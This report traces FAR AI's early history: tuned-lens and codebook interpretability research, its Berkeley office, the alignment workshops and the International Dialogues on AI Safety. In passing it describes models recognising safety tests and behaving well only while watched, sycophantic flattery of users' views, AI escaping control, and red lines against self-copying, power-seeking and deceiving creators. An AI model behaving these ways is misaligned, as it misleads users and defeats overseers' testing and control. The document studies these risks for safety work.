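$$\text{TunedLens}(h) = \text{LogitLens}(Ah + b)$$

LayerNorm is a standard rescaling. The matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ are the translation, and each layer has its own. The researchers left the model unchanged and adjusted $A$ and $b$ until the lens's output was as close as possible to the model's final prediction. They used this prediction as the target, rather than the word that actually came next, so that the lens would not learn to work out answers the model had not reached.

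Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens predicted the model's final output better than the logit lens on every model they tried, up to 20 billion parameters. It was also much less biased towards particular words. To check whether the lens relied on the same information as the model, they erased the features that most affected the lens. This generally had a large effect on the model's output too.

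One possible use of the tuned lens was detecting prompt injection. Tracking how a prediction developed across the layers detected the attack almost perfectly on five of nine multiple-choice tasks. But an existing method that used only the middle layer did equally well on those five, better on two of the others and worse on one, so this was a weak argument for the tuned lens.

The lens shows a model's provisional prediction at each layer but not how the model computes it. Each new model also needs its own lens, which took under an hour to train on eight graphics processors. Researchers were still using the lens in 2026, when *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* applied it to recent Qwen, Llama and Gemma models reading sequences from a random process whose ideal predictions could be calculated. The models' predictions were closest to the ideal in the early and middle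 layers, and the later layers moved them slightly further away.

### Forcing a model to use discrete codes

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to many unrelated things, and each neuron is usually active to some degree. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) tried to change a neural network so that its internals would be easier to interpret.

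The researchers took a trained model and gave its layers codebooks, each a collection of learned patterns called codes. Whenever a layer produces its usual list of numbers, the codebook finds the few codes most similar to that list and passes on only their sum, so each code is either on or off. The researchers then trained the whole model further so that it could work under this restriction. They worked out what a code stood for by looking at the text that switched it on, then tested that interpretation by switching the code on themselves and watching what the model did.

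They first tried this on a small model that had learned to predict sequences from an artificial machine with 100 possible states. Individual codes came to stand for individual states. When a code for a state was on, the machine was in that state 97.1% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons. When the researchers swapped in the code for a different state, the model continued the sequence as if the machine were in that state. In a language model trained on children's stories, they could switch on the codes for a topic such as dragons to make the model write a story about it.

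Tamkin and colleagues described the loss in performance as modest, but it depended heavily on how many codes they allowed at once. In the artificial task, the original model produced valid sequences 96.8% of the time. The rate was 63.7% for the version they analysed in detail, which allowed only one code at a time, and 95.8% for a version that allowed 128.

On Wikipedia text, a model with 410 million parameters predicted the next word correctly 50.5% of the time without codebooks and 46.7% with eight codes at a time. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters also scored about 46.7%. Using codebooks therefore lowered accuracy about as much as shrinking the model by more than half, a loss that a company would be unlikely to accept in a product. The modified model may also work differently from the original one that people want to understand.

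FAR AI has listed no further papers on codebook features. Its interpretability work in 2025 and 2026 includes several papers on sparse autoencoders, which also break a model's activity into a small number of active features but do not require retraining the model. But in February 2025, FAR AI listed a paper reporting that the features sparse autoencoders find in image models can be highly unstable.

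### Which papers were FAR AI's own?

*All Publications* has 15 entries dated between the launch in July 2022 and 1 December 2023, two more than the 13 papers FAR AI claimed. Two of the 15 came out before the launch, the first language-feedback paper in April 2022 and a theoretical paper on RLHF by Korbak, Perez and Christopher Buckley in May 2022. Leaving them out gives 13, which may be how FAR AI reached its total. But FAR AI dates one of the remaining papers to 7 August 2022, only weeks after the launch, so most of the work on it must have been done before then.

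The moral survey comes closest of the research above to being FAR AI's own. One of its two lead authors, Nino Scherrer, was at FAR AI, and the other, Claudia Shi, was at both FAR AI and Columbia. The remaining two authors were at Columbia.

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a joint effort with New York University. Ian McKenzie and Ethan Perez held positions at both institutions. Gleave, Berzins and other FAR AI staff handled the prize money, and the contestants supplied the tasks. The language-feedback work began at New York University without FAR AI, but four of the seven authors on the 2023 paper listed both institutions.

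The tuned lens was mainly a project of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Six of the paper's eight authors were at EleutherAI, including Nora Belrose. Belrose was also at FAR AI, as was one other author. Codebook features was a collaboration with Stanford, where Alex Tamkin did the work before moving to Anthropic. Of its three authors, only Mohammad Taufeeque was at FAR AI.

FAR AI's contribution to the 13 papers ranged from leading a project to supplying one or two of the authors. That is a reasonable record for an organisation that set out to provide researchers with collaborators, but it is much weaker evidence of what FAR AI's own small technical team could produce.

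## What did it do to build the field beyond its own research?

FAR AI also spent money and staff time on people who had no part in its papers. It opened an office for them, hosted workshops, and helped bring Chinese and Western scientists together to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. It made some educational material too, including AI Digest, a website it built with the group Sage Futures to show the public how quickly language models were improving.

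### A shared office in Berkeley

FAR Labs opened in downtown Berkeley in March 2023. It had about 30 members by October and about 40 by December, most of them from four "anchor" organisations. *What's New at FAR.AI* names three of the occupants: FAR AI itself, MATS, and AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop. Several independent researchers also worked there.

Members got a desk or private office, meals and a gym. They had to be working on AI safety or something close to it, which could include governance, advocacy or fundraising. In October FAR AI was looking for one to three more organisations and a handful of individuals, to bring the total to between 40 and 50 members. It reached the lower end of that range within about two months. It also held a weekly seminar, whose speakers included people from Oxford University and the research group Rethink Priorities. FAR AI hoped that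 people who shared an office would share knowledge and start projects together. The membership figures show that people wanted the space, but not whether it improved anyone's research.

Members' dues paid for the office's daily operations, while grants were to pay for training programmes, workshops and outside visitors. FAR AI said it ran the office at cost or at a slight loss, and wanted dues to cover the office and community space completely. It was a tenant itself, so some of the dues came from its own budget.

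Good Ventures lists a $280,000 grant from Open Philanthropy for FAR Labs and a later one of $1.7 million over three years. Its entry for the later grant dates the first support to March 2023, the month the office opened, so some of the $280,000 probably went on setting up the office. FAR AI had always planned to fund programmes with grants, so dues may still have covered the rent and meals, but FAR Labs as a whole continued to need a large donor.

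### Who organised the San Francisco workshop?

Researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Cambridge and New York University organised the first Alignment Workshop, which 80 machine learning researchers attended in San Francisco on 27 and 28 February 2023. FAR AI now hosts the recordings and presents the meeting as the start of its own series. On its page about the event, *San Francisco Alignment Workshop*, it credits researchers from AI companies and universities and claims no role for itself.

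FAR AI wrote in its December review that it had organised two workshops in 2023, with around 150 participants in total. The San Francisco and New Orleans workshops together drew well over 200, so San Francisco can't have been one of the two. The second, alongside New Orleans, was most likely the October meeting of Chinese and Western scientists.

Some people with ties to FAR AI took part. Ethan Perez gave a short talk, and Jacob Steinhardt, whose lab was one of FAR's first trial clients, gave a longer one. Gleave seems to have been in the audience. Their presence does not make FAR AI an organiser, and it probably took on the series sometime between February and December.

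Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, opened the meeting with "Confronting the Possibility of AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. In *AGI Safety*, a talk at the New Orleans workshop, Gleave (2023) remembered Sutskever's speech as an excellent case for taking AGI seriously, but recalled sensing "a bit of hesitation" even then. OpenAI released GPT-4 about two weeks after the meeting, and its abilities surprised Gleave and many others in the field.

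Ajeya Cotra spoke on why "situational awareness" makes safety hard to measure. A model has situational awareness if it knows that it is an AI model and can work out what is happening to it, for example that someone is testing it. A model that scores well on a safety test may be safe, or it may have recognised the test and behaved well while it lasted. More testing of the same kind would not show which explanation is correct.

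### New Orleans

FAR AI hosted the second workshop in New Orleans on 10 and 11 December 2023, just before NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, which was convenient for researchers already travelling there. Tan (2024), in *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023*, reported 149 participants, a keynote, 12 presentations and 25 lightning talks, plus an evening party with more than 500 guests. Gleave named Dan Hendrycks, who runs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, as a co-organiser.

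Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, gave the keynote, "Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment". Bengio wanted to apply Bayesian methods to alignment. An ordinary neural network usually learns one way of fitting its data, even if several others fit equally well. A Bayesian system keeps the alternatives and gives each a probability. If one plausible reading of the evidence implies that an action would be disastrous, the system can take that into account, and in principle put a number on the risk. There are far too many possible explanations to list, so Bengio suggested using GFlowNets, neural networks that learn to generate candidate explanations in proportion to how probable they are. In the keynote, Bengio also argued for coordinated global governance and a network of AI labs under democratic control.

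Gleave's talk set out the workshop's framework. It divided the large risks into misuse by people and "rogue AI", in which a system does harm that nobody asked for. Gleave argued that AI would not have to be smarter than people to be hard to oversee. If it merely thought 50 times faster, people would seem almost like statues to it, and even a helpful system would have to wait a long time for each human reply. Society could let AI work at full speed without understanding most of what it did, or slow it to a human pace and lose much of the benefit. Gleave disliked both options and admitted to having no full answer.

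Gleave cited sycophancy as evidence that harmful tendencies can appear by accident. Language models including GPT-4 tended to praise an argument if the user claimed to love it and criticize the same argument if the user claimed to hate it. Their developers had often been trying to prevent this, and training on human feedback made some forms of it worse. Gleave did not expect sycophancy itself to cause a catastrophe, but saw it as a warning that more dangerous tendencies could arise in the same way.

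The workshop's four themes followed from this. Oversight means telling a system what good behaviour is. Gleave illustrated robustness with the KataGo attack. Robustness without oversight would be worse than having neither, because the system would reliably do the wrong thing. Interpretability would help researchers learn why a system had failed, and governance would get developers to use the safety methods that worked.

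Tan was generous in writing that the workshop "brought AI alignment into the mainstream". Gleave had told the same audience that the subject had already gone mainstream, and many of the speakers listed in *New Orleans Alignment Workshop*, FAR AI's page about the event, were established alignment researchers. A more modest benefit is that 149 people from companies, universities, charities and government agencies met, and some of them probably found collaborators.

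FAR AI continued the series with workshops in Vienna, Singapore, San Diego, London and, in July 2026, Seoul, according to *Past Events*.

### How many people came?

Besides its conflicting totals of "around 150" and "more than 160" participants, the December review gives a figure of 140 for New Orleans alone.

The version of *What's New at FAR.AI* that Gleave posted to the AI Alignment Forum on 4 December explains part of this. In it, FAR AI "will soon be hosting" the workshop, for "over 140 researchers", so somebody must have changed the website's text after the event but kept its date of 1 December. The 140 was probably an estimate made before the workshop and left unchanged in the edit. Tan's 149, published the following February, is the better figure.

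The forum copy already gave the total as "more than 160", so FAR AI was counting people who had not yet arrived. The 19 people who signed the October statement and the roughly 140 expected in New Orleans add up to about 160. "Around 150" looks like a rougher total for the same two events. At least seven of the October signatories also spoke in New Orleans, so the number of different people was slightly lower than the sum.

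### The first International Dialogue on AI Safety

Four senior scientists convened the October meeting, the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS): Bengio; Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, also a Turing Award winner; Stuart Russell of Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua dean and former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The participants met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, and published their statement on 31 October. FAR AI's event listings give that as the date of the meeting, but it took place earlier in the month, according to the press release, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

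The release names three partners without ranking them: FAR AI, the Ditchley Foundation and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded and heads. FAR AI claims a larger role in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*, saying it "organized and facilitated" the event. This is plausible because the press contact, Fynn Heide, used a FAR AI email address. Heide was a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, and developed the meeting with FAR AI and Conor McGurk. The Ditchley Foundation specialises in private discussions between people who disagree, and presumably provided the house. FAR AI seems to have done much of the practical work, but scientists as prominent as Yao and Bengio were much better placed to persuade their peers to come.

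Nineteen people, including Gleave and Heide, signed the joint statement. Four of them held posts at Chinese institutions. The signatories warned that people could soon use AI to help make weapons of mass destruction and that future systems might escape human control altogether. They made four main proposals.

**Registration.** Anyone creating, selling or using a model above a certain level of capability would have to register it, including open-source copies and modified versions. Gleave said that someone opening a restaurant has to report it to the city, whereas a company could train an enormous AI model without telling anyone. The signatories did not propose a threshold or a way to measure capability. Registering every user of a freely downloadable model would be much harder than registering the few companies able to build one.

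Independent auditors would check the security and safety of the most advanced models. Developers would also have to give the authorities their risk assessments and predict how their systems would behave in outside tests. The predictions are a clever addition because a developer whose forecasts keep failing does not understand its own model.

The statement called for red lines that AI systems must not cross. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. Developers of the most advanced models would have to convince regulators, during training and again before release, that their systems would not cross these lines. Russell said developers who can't show this "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." The statement did not name the lines, but Gleave later gave as examples an AI system causing a death and one trying to copy itself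 without permission. A company can shut down every copy of a model it keeps on its own servers, but this may be impossible once other people have downloaded it.

FAR AI's chief executive signed a call for leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and for governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion. FAR AI is a non-profit that does safety research, so some of that money could have gone to it.

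The signatories published the statement in English and Chinese, and the Chinese text is firmer in two places. It uses the equivalent of "will" where the English text says that AI "may" pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades. It also describes the regulators' role in enforcing red lines as giving approval, which sounds more like licensing than the English "to regulators' satisfaction". These may just be a translator's choices, but an outsider might have expected the Chinese version to be more cautious.

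### What such meetings can achieve, and what they risk

On the day the statement came out, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide to running this kind of event. It focuses on unofficial meetings between mostly technical experts from the United States, China and elsewhere. The third author, Fynn Heide, was IDAIS's press contact and signed the statement, so the guide is a good source for how people close to IDAIS thought about it, but not an outside assessment.

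The paper described two main expected benefits. Participants might understand the risks better and share that understanding with their institutions, and the contacts they made might help lead to formal agreements, as networks of experts seem to have done in nuclear arms control. A public statement could also help. If American and Chinese developers each assume that the other will ignore safety, both have a reason to hold back on safety themselves. Learning that experts on the other side are worried too might weaken that assumption. Gleave drew this lesson from Ditchley and rejected the argument that responsible developers must rush because somebody less careful will otherwise get there first.

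A meeting could also backfire. Talk about powerful AI might leave participants more excited about building it, or more worried about losing a race. Attendees might damage their careers if people at home see them as helping a rival, and officials might resent scientists who appear to be conducting their own foreign policy. Participants could also accidentally reveal technical knowledge that helps others build stronger systems. Guest and colleagues advised organisers to invite people from third countries, avoid discussing military uses and discourage technical specifics.

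They also expected Chinese participants to have closer links to their government than American ones, which could limit what they felt able to say. One signatory of the Ditchley statement, HongJiang Zhang, chaired the Beijing Academy of AI, which the guide describes as a quasi-government organisation. A signature from someone in his position may carry more weight in Beijing than an American professor's does in Washington, but it is harder to know how freely it was given.

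IDAIS followed some of this advice. It included Canadian, British and other European participants and published a statement. The guide recommended meeting somewhere on fairly good terms with both powers, such as Singapore or Switzerland. IDAIS met in Britain, which was less neutral because it is a close American ally. But Britain was about to host the first government summit on AI safety, and the scientists wanted to influence it.

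### What became of IDAIS

Heide and McGurk went on to found the Safe AI Forum, which has run IDAIS since. FAR AI, which had itself begun under another charity's fiscal sponsorship, took on the forum as a fiscally sponsored project in 2023. FAR AI dates the forum's separation to the second half of 2024 in *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, but did not announce that it was complete until May 2025, in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*. Gleave joined the forum's board in a personal capacity.

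By June 2026 IDAIS had met five times. Its main proposals are described in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* and, for the London meeting, in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

| Meeting | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Registration, audits, red lines, a third of research budgets for safety |
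| Beijing, March 2024 | Specific red lines, including AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power, deceives its creators or helps build weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice, September 2024 | International agreements for AI emergencies, and stronger safety guarantees from developers |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Red lines that outsiders can verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start |
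| London, 2026 | Joint action by states against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

Participants at the Beijing meeting named the red lines, whose absence had been the largest gap in the first statement. They also met senior Chinese officials, who the organisers said were enthusiastic about the proposal. The London statement was narrower and more urgent. Its signatories expected that within a year, people with little technical skill would gain some of a state's cyberattack capabilities.

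There is no good evidence that any government or company has adopted a proposal because of IDAIS. In New Orleans, Gleave was very optimistic about an international agreement and pointed to the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries including the United States and China had signed at the British summit in November 2023. But that declaration expressed shared concern and created none of the four measures. Registration came closest to early adoption in the United States, where President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs. Biden signed that order the day before the Ditchley statement appeared, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Governments have since made other rules that resemble parts of the statement, but Guest and colleagues noted in 2023 that audits and evaluations before release were already prominent proposals.

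The red lines have not become an international agreement. IDAIS called for them again in Shanghai in 2025, and a separate campaign then urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. None of the leading developers seems to have made the one-third spending commitment.

The hope that unofficial talks would lead to official ones has come closer to being fulfilled. In September 2026, the month Xi Jinping visited the White House, *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the two governments had started a dialogue. By then scientists from both countries had been meeting through IDAIS for almost three years. Some of them may have helped bring the dialogue about, but AI had become so important to both governments that they had plenty of reasons to talk without scientists' encouragement.
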